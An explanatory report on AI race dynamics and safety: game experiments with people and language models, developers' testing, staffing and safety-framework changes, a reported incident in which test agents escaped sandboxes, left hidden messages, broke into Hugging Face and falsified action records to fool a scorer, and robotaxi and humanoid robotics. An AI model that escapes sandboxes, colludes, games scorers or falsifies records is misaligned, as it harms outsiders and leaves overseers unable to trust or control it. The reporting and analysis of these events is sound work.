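Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished the experiment. They received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect how they played, so they asked each player to pick one of six gambles before the race. The gamble a player picked didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

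The difference between the 10% version and the others is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added that version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. The difference isn't statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, and accounts for players being paired.

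Players responded more clearly to their rival's last move. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise the chance of switching from 50% to 65%, for example.

The evidence on falling behind is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done, as these figures, calculated from the paper's estimates, show:

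| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

After two Safe choices, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind and a 43% chance when one step ahead. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. One likely reason is that Unsafe choices move players ahead, so habitually reckless players tend to be in front.

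Even the effect of the rival's move is uncertain. In another analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race, the estimate falls by about half and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating them as causal. But the finding fits earlier experiments in which people tended to copy their partner's last move in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

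People also reacted much less to risk than evolutionary theory predicts. A version of the model with four simple strategies, at its main setting, predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and only 2% when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring these predictions closer to the human results only by assuming that a strategy's success has little influence on whether players copy it.

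### How language models played

Pham and colleagues had each model play against a copy of itself, with 60 players per model.

| Player | Unsafe in the first five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | nearly 100% | – | nearly 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
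| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The columns for each risk level cover whole races, except that the human figures start with the second round. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but players with similar averages can behave differently. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe far less often than they did.

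People's play also varied much more than any one model's. The researchers sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. If several companies relied on the same model for strategic advice, they might all react to a rival in the same way.

Instructions changed the models' choices far more than the risk level usually did. In the prompt, Pham and colleagues gave the company's executive one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's score in this game is therefore poor evidence of a settled preference for safety.

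It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the state of the race after another move only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. The seven models may understand the game better, but five of them are small, inexpensive versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

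Other games have given different results. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models tended to cooperate when the prompt described a game with several rounds in which both sides could gain. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), models playing developers, regulators and users were less trusting and less cooperative than theory predicts.

### Three to five companies

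Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with more companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, compared with about 55% in the two-company races.

Something other than the number of rivals could have caused that jump, because the game's payoffs and prompts also changed. The companies share a fixed income of 4 points a round, and choosing Safe still takes 1 point from each company that does so. If all of them choose Safe, two companies earn 1 point each per round, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 each. Safety becomes harder to sustain as companies are added, which may also happen in a crowded market, but this design can't separate that pressure from the effect of having more rivals to beat.

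Position in the race had a modest effect on GPT-5-nano's choices. When the prompt didn't describe the executive's attitude to risk, the model chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the prompt described a bolder executive, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place, probably because the most reckless players had already moved to the front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about equally often in every position.

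### From players to corporations

Neither experiment measures how much competition reduces safety, because every player had a rival. An Unsafe choice also earned at least 1.4 points more in every round, so some players may have chosen it for the income alone. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would need a version in which people play alone with the same speeds, payments and risks.

The human players also decided alone, within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake. A corporation has a board, lawyers and insurers who can stop a risky release, but also investors who may demand one. Its executives mostly risk other people's money, and the sums are billions of times larger. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters most.

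Like several of the economic models, the game has no customers who might leave an unsafe company. Han and colleagues' original model did include a chance that an Unsafe company is caught and earns nothing that round. This chance had little effect in short races, where the prize dominates, but was one of the main influences in long ones. In the game, players also cannot lose more than they have earned in the race, whereas a court can make a company compensate the people it harms.

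Players could also see every choice their rival had made. Real companies see when a rival releases a product, but very little of how the rival tested it. Executives who copy what they can see may match a rival's speed without knowing whether it came from skipping tests or from better engineering.

The game's largest omission is harm to outsiders, which is part of what Gan calls the hazard externality. A setback hurts only the company that took the risk. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe together earn 4.4 points more than two careful players, and cause 0.2 setbacks on average. If each setback did more than 22 points of harm to other people, which is less than a quarter of the prize, society would be worse off. Only concern for others could then make the players more careful, and neither study tested whether people have enough of it.

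Han and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the careful rival also loses its earnings in a setback. This change made almost no difference in short races, because that rival had already lost the prize. In long races it made Unsafe development more common, because being careful no longer protected a company from its rival's recklessness.

Role-playing exercises include more of the real setting but are less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. The companies usually ended up racing, and cooperation usually required governments to step in. These are the impressions of the people who ran the sessions, and they designed the game around a race, so the racing is unsurprising. They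 also noticed that companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. Researchers can look for the same pattern in the record of real AI developers.

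## What competition has done to safety work at AI developers

A developer in a hurry can shorten its safety tests, give its safety researchers less staff and computing power, weaken its public commitments, or use powerful models internally before it has controls for them. There is some evidence of each. It is harder to show that competition was the reason, because a company without rivals might also neglect safety to save money. The best evidence comes from cases where managers cited a release date as their reason for skipping safety work.

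Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which has had the most serious known incident. Many of its former employees have also spoken publicly, so it may look worse than companies whose staff keep quiet.

### Less time for testing

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's May 2024 launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began. Members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new procedure for catastrophic risks, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

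According to the Sun Journal, a member of the OpenAI team that ran the tests said a week had been long enough to finish them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners". William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a wider pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates.

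A week of testing may have been enough for that model. But the leaders set the date first, so acting on a bad result would have meant stopping a launch the whole company expected.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. A developer that went back to six months of testing would now have to skip releases. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who estimated that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 takes three to six months. New versions come out more often than that. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, released two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for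 October.

Frequent releases don't prove that testing is thin, since a new version may differ little from the last one and many tests can be automated. Test results can also still stop a launch. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for. It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authority and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

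OpenAI's decision to cancel the model shows that competition hasn't turned its testing into a formality. But the decision cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still selling. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the incident at Hugging Face that summer. It would be stronger evidence if a company cancelled a model after falling behind, with nothing recent to sell in its place.

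### Fewer people and chips for safety

Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025). This is one critic's estimate, and it counts only departures. OpenAI may have hired other people to do similar work.

The best-known figure for computing power devoted to safety comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 to give 20% of what it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders had left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as its capacity grew. If a company's capacity doubles every year for three years, 20% of the original amount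 is only 2.5% of the new total.

Other companies disclose even less about how much computing power their safety researchers get. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Those efforts include research, public information and advocacy for regulation, so the safety researchers' share of computing power can't be worked out from that phrase. In modeling the race, Gan had to assume that safety research gets 5% of computing power.

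A falling share isn't always a bad sign, because a safety team can grow while the rest of the company grows faster. Whether the team is growing fast enough depends on its work. Writing a clear policy on dangerous chemistry takes little more effort when a company has more chips, but reviewing what AI agents do takes more effort as the number of agents rises.

### Looser promises

Developers have published frameworks for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In an August 2026 letter, reproduced by thezvi, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three of them what they had promised. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build bigger models grew faster than its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop development if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at a critical threshold until it had strong safeguards.

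The frameworks also allow exceptions, and several depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

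Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework treats some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. The framework says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

A footnote in Anthropic's safety policy used to allow the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. The policy's third version, from February 2026, went further and dropped the general promise to hold back even if rivals did not. Anthropic reasoned that if it held back alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may change again.

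OpenAI's clause has the most conditions, but it ties the company's standard to a rival's. Suppose the least careful developer has safeguards that rate 3 out of 10 and OpenAI requires 8. The condition about rivals would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above 3, and only its own judgement about the overall risk would keep them higher. Google's wording is looser still, because Google can rely on it even if no rival does anything new.

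These clauses have some justification. If a competitor already makes a dangerous capability freely available, a company that withholds it may protect nobody and lose its customers. The same reasoning applies in Tan's economic model to disasters that a firm's restraint can't prevent. But the company that decides whether the exception applies gains from deciding that it does.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, saw a similar shift in the company's attitude. In Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting* (2025), he objects to a blog post in which OpenAI seemed to argue that it should hold something back only if there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

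GPT-6 Astra tested OpenAI's promise about critical thresholds. In August 2026, thezvi writes, OpenAI treated the model as having reached the threshold, locked it down and took extra precautions. OpenAI released it in early September. The company may have kept its promise, if the safeguards it added in those weeks were strong enough, but its framework lets OpenAI decide whether they were. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

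### Powerful models inside the company

Release tests protect the public from released models, but companies use their newest models internally first. Competition gives companies a strong reason to use these models widely in-house, because a model that does research helps build its successor. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". Developers also run thousands of copies of unreleased models during training and testing.

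The most serious incident so far began in OpenAI's tests of how well its models can break into computers. In these tests, OpenAI gives a model practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and switches off the safeguards that customers' versions have. In July 2026, models being tested got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

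OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for help outside. OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had worked out how to leave each other messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to try to learn how to fool the scoring program.

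Press accounts date the start of the incident anywhere from May to July 9. The two organisations' own accounts fit together as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| May 26 | An agent gets internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
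| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the software store, and the security team opens an incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests on a rebuilt store, and agents start a new message board the same day |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Hundreds of agents take part in breaking into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
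| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alarm, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The alarm came nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access and eight days after the break-in began. Researchers later reviewed the activity and found that OpenAI's agents had already probed Hugging Face for weaknesses in May, according to CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

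The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI says the breach did not affect its products or customers' data.

### What monitoring missed

OpenAI already had a system that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The older version might have done worse, because OpenAI tuned its monitors after the incident, knowing what had happened.

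OpenAI made this finding itself. The outside investigators spent six days on site, focused mostly on the period from July 7 to 13, and did not review OpenAI's investigation or remedies. They took no payment, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records assessed contained some small falsification. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but human reviewers and monitoring software rely on the same records.

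In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, although smaller ones continued. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and began to require monitoring of every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

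A leading company can slow down alone, at least for some weeks and after a public embarrassment. One did so and still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The warning before the incident

The closest thing to direct evidence that a deadline weakened safety work is a New York Times article published on September 29 and reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). It says that two employees emailed executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

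OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and fixes the flaws that outside researchers find. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve faster. The reply appears in a Chinese summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. In the summary, Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, describes OpenAI as a lab that grew very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than about strengthening its infrastructure.

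The article and OpenAI's own findings together suggest that the monitors weren't running in July because executives put the schedule ahead of employees' requests for better monitoring. OpenAI now says that monitors would have caught the agents in time.

But no launch date can have applied directly to the model that caused most of the damage, because it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The executives may have created a habit of testing quickly that spread to other models, but the emails alone don't establish that.

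### Haste, or problems that every developer has?

A slower company would have avoided some of these failures and not others:

| Failure | Would more time have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Agents used software flaws that were unknown at the time | Probably not. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, though it could have cut off the shared store entirely |
| Training rewarded some kinds of cheating | Partly. Nobody has a reliable cure, but OpenAI later saw the cheating increase in records it already had |
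| No monitors on the hacking tests | Probably. OpenAI had the software and used it elsewhere |
| The team that saw the signs in May didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage | Only if the company had also had clear rules for reporting such signs |
| Tests resumed three days after the security team opened an incident | Probably. OpenAI hadn't yet understood what the agents were doing |

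The impossible tasks were another easily avoidable mistake. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Someone could have checked or removed those tasks before launching tens of thousands of agents.

Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, and Amodei warns against treating the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure. Both companies face the same competition, so their incidents could be the result of either haste or immature technology. Telling these causes apart would require a fair comparison with a developer that has equally capable models but no rivals, and no such developer exists.

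Better investigations could help, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including the models themselves, complete records, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. Investigators could then retrain a model without some of the data and see whether the misconduct disappears. If it did, a choice about training would be the cause. Interviews could show whether anyone had proposed a safer option and, if so, why managers rejected it.

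OpenAI may also be worse at safety than its rivals for reasons specific to the company. 杨 reports that it has had over a dozen alarming incidents, more than other developers. That count is hard to interpret because OpenAI has spent months searching its records and telling the organisations affected, and companies that search less will find fewer incidents. Kokotajlo, now a critic of OpenAI, blames its poor security and sloppy training but doesn't think other developers are much better.

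### Investors and bills

Shareholders who want quick growth might press a developer to release models sooner. At Anthropic they would struggle to force this by voting, because the co-founders keep control. Later in the month of its stock-market listing, the company announced a delay in training its next model.

Anthropic's contracts may put it under more commercial pressure than its shareholders do. Its fixed commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $80 million a day, which it must pay from sales or new investment. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The founders can keep doing this only while enough revenue remains to meet those commitments.

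OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, a month before the break-in. A company about to sell shares has reason both to show fast growth and to avoid another scandal. OpenAI paused training and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after the filing, so the prospect of a listing didn't prevent either decision. Investors in companies that are already listed have so far visibly punished heavy spending.

### The race to the top

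Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also drive a "race to the top", in which a company that leads in safety makes its rivals copy it. For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

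One recent episode fits this account. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would follow (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). But politicians and OpenAI's own staff were demanding something similar by then, two months after the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic's example may only have determined which remedy OpenAI chose.

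In the following weeks, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the break-in. One, the technical contact for METR and Redwood, said the reason given was the way they had communicated with METR. The three warned that their colleagues would be afraid to speak up. OpenAI denied that it fires people for raising concerns, said the three had mishandled sensitive information more than once, and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute.

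Recruits, customers and journalists can reward a company only for safety practices they can see, such as publishing risk assessments or giving evaluators access. In early July hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known that its monitors weren't running on a hacking test, so hardly any candidate could have turned down a job there because of it. Embedded evaluators might make such gaps visible, which would give companies more reason to compete on safety.

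Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, since a company can do more to raise other developers' standards when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, thought the speeding up was outweighing the improvement in standards and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real but believed the company was trying its best (Axios).

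Customers' demand for reliable products is a stronger force, and the Hugging Face incident shows its strength and its limits. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had built those protections for its products, where a model that attacked other people's computers would drive customers away, but it hadn't extended them to a test that no customer would see. The test put outsiders such as Hugging Face at risk, and they had no contract with OpenAI to cancel. Customers make a company take account of harm to themselves, but harm to outsiders remains what the economic models call a hazard externality.

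The other argument for speed is that safety researchers need strong models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. Studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident received over a thousand complete records of agents cooperating, arguing and cheating, which no earlier model could have produced.

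In their economic model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate. If stronger AI models speed it up, a company that slows down loses some safety knowledge as well as some capability. That is a reason to have strong models to study, but not to train the next one quickly. Amodei now argues for slower progress because today's models already offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and researchers need time to study them.

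## The race in robots and self-driving cars, and its safety record

Outsiders can check a self-driving car maker's safety claims more easily than an AI developer's, because a car that hits somebody usually leaves witnesses, a police report and vehicle damage. Regulators can also take the cars off the road. For robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that carry paying passengers, the evidence about their safety is fairly good. There is little evidence for humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, because few of them work outside their makers' own buildings.

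### Why companies are investing now

For decades, industrial robots repeated movements that engineers had programmed, and a factory that changed its product had to pay for new programming. A robot foundation model might remove much of that cost. Engineers train it on text, images and recordings of robots at work to turn a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into motor commands. The text and images already cover cups and sinks, so the model should need fewer robot recordings for each new task.

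In March 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics and Nvidia released GR00T N1, both AI models for controlling robots. Each company can profit from its model without building a successful robot itself. Nvidia sells chips and simulation software to many competing robot makers, much as it does to competing AI developers.

Robots have also become cheaper. Unitree, a Chinese maker, priced its H1 humanoid at about $90,000 in 2023, its smaller G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and its still smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. Part of that drop is because the cheaper models can't do heavy work. But humanoids use motors, batteries and sensors similar to those in electric cars and drones, which Chinese factories already make in huge numbers.

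Executives also believe that the company with the most machines in use will collect the most training data, improve fastest and then sell even more machines. If they are right, a company that waits may never catch up.

### Does the largest fleet win?

The theory doesn't explain how a company gets its first robots into use, because customers won't buy a robot that doesn't work yet. Tesla avoided this problem with its cars because customers bought and drove them, and corrected the driving software when it made mistakes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla has no such fleet of its humanoid robot, Optimus, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

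If each robot cost $50,000 to make, 20,000 robots would cost $1 billion. Few start-ups could afford that, but it is less than 1% of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026. Companies that already build data centres can therefore fund a robot fleet even if it earns nothing.

Such a fleet would produce many recordings. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its π0 model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which 10,000 robots could record in an hour. But a robot that keeps folding the same towel soon stops producing anything new. In 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a later model, π0.5, on recordings from a growing number of places and tested it in homes that were not in the recordings. With about 100 training locations, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. A company can record in 100 homes without a large fleet. The tasks were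 simple chores, though, and the model still made mistakes, so a large fleet may be more useful for finding rare failures.

Smaller companies can also pool their data. In Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project led by Google DeepMind, 21 institutions combined more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the models individual laboratories had developed for their own robots.

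Simulation is another substitute for real data. An engineer can build a virtual kitchen, vary the lighting and the position of the cup, and let thousands of virtual robots practise at once. This works well for walking, because engineers can simulate a hard foot on a hard floor quite accurately. Cloth, cables and soft fingertips are much harder to simulate, and a robot may learn tricks that only work in the simulator. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such simulations, said in 2025 that it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations in 11 hours, and that adding them to real recordings improved GR00T N1's performance by 40%. That result still depended on having some real data.

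Video of people doing chores is far more plentiful than robot data, but it doesn't record how hard a hand grips. Figure, a Californian start-up that makes humanoid robots, said in September 2025 that it had used only human video to teach its robot to find its way through cluttered rooms. That task requires little information about force, so the result may not carry over to washing a glass.

Self-driving cars provide the best test of the theory so far. When Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it had millions of cars with cameras on the road, but it put an employee in each robotaxi to supervise it. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had about 1,500 cars and had offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel since 2020. The simple version of the theory can't explain why Tesla was behind with by far the larger fleet. But the comparison doesn't establish that data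 is unimportant, because Waymo also started years earlier and uses laser sensors and detailed maps.

Suppose a robot's failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in useful data. If one company's robot fails 20 times in 1,000 attempts, a rival with ten times the data would have a robot that fails 10 times. That difference could win the rival a lot of customers. But the first company could still close the gap by buying recordings or finding a better training method, so a modest lead in data is a weak reason to skip safety tests.

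### Machines at work and machines promised

Robot makers publish figures for factory capacity, production, shipments and robots in use, which are easily confused. For example, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus humanoids a week in August 2026, about ten times the second-quarter rate. But most of them stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection, and the ones in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

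Tesla's managers are reportedly aiming to build more than 1,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2026 and eventually about 20,000. On the company's third-quarter call, Musk said outside customers would get their first robots around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla needs to improve the robots' AI and hands and make them durable enough not to wear out after a month. In December, Musk repeated the date without saying how many robots Tesla would build (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

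| Machines | At work or delivered | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | 4,488 cars (November 2026) | 8,000 by the end of 2026; 20,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Baidu robotaxis | 250,000 driverless rides a week (October 2025) | At least 1,000 cars in Dubai by 2028 |
| Tesla Optimus | Several hundred built a week (August 2026), mostly for internal use | Outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
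| Boston Dynamics Atlas (Hyundai) | First production robots due in 2026, for Hyundai and Google DeepMind | A factory for 30,000 robots a year by 2028 |
| Figure humanoids | An 11-month trial at a BMW plant, which ended in 2025 | A factory line for up to 12,000 a year |
| Unitree humanoids | More than 5,500 shipped in 2025, many for research and education | – |
| Amazon warehouse robots | More than one million (mid-2025) | – |

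The figures for Baidu, Amazon and the humanoid makers other than Tesla come from the companies themselves, and several are a year old. Even so, the columns differ most for humanoids. Musk claims nobody is close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese car maker XPeng are at least as far along.

Most of Amazon's robots are ordinary wheeled machines that carry shelves or packages around a warehouse, but they are in daily commercial use and are the best evidence that companies can profit from robots. Gordon Burtch and colleagues compared Amazon's warehouses with and without robots and found that those with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. This is probably because robots take over heavy carrying and leave people with faster, more repetitive work.

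Waymo leads the robotaxi companies in the United States. It operated in 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) and 15 in October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California alone in September.

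DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars and will pay for some of them out of $5 billion of new debt. Its target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) already looks out of reach, because Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year.

Tesla has fallen far short of its robotaxi targets. In July 2025 Elon Musk said its robotaxis would probably reach half of the US population by the end of the year. By then the service operated in Austin and around San Francisco, and its San Francisco cars still had human drivers.

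### Uber's test crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings the following year. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the last seconds in detail:

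| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and leaves the braking to the operator |
| About 1 | The operator, who has been looking down towards a phone, looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

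A driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop from 45 mph in about 200 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Phone records showed the operator was streaming a television programme.

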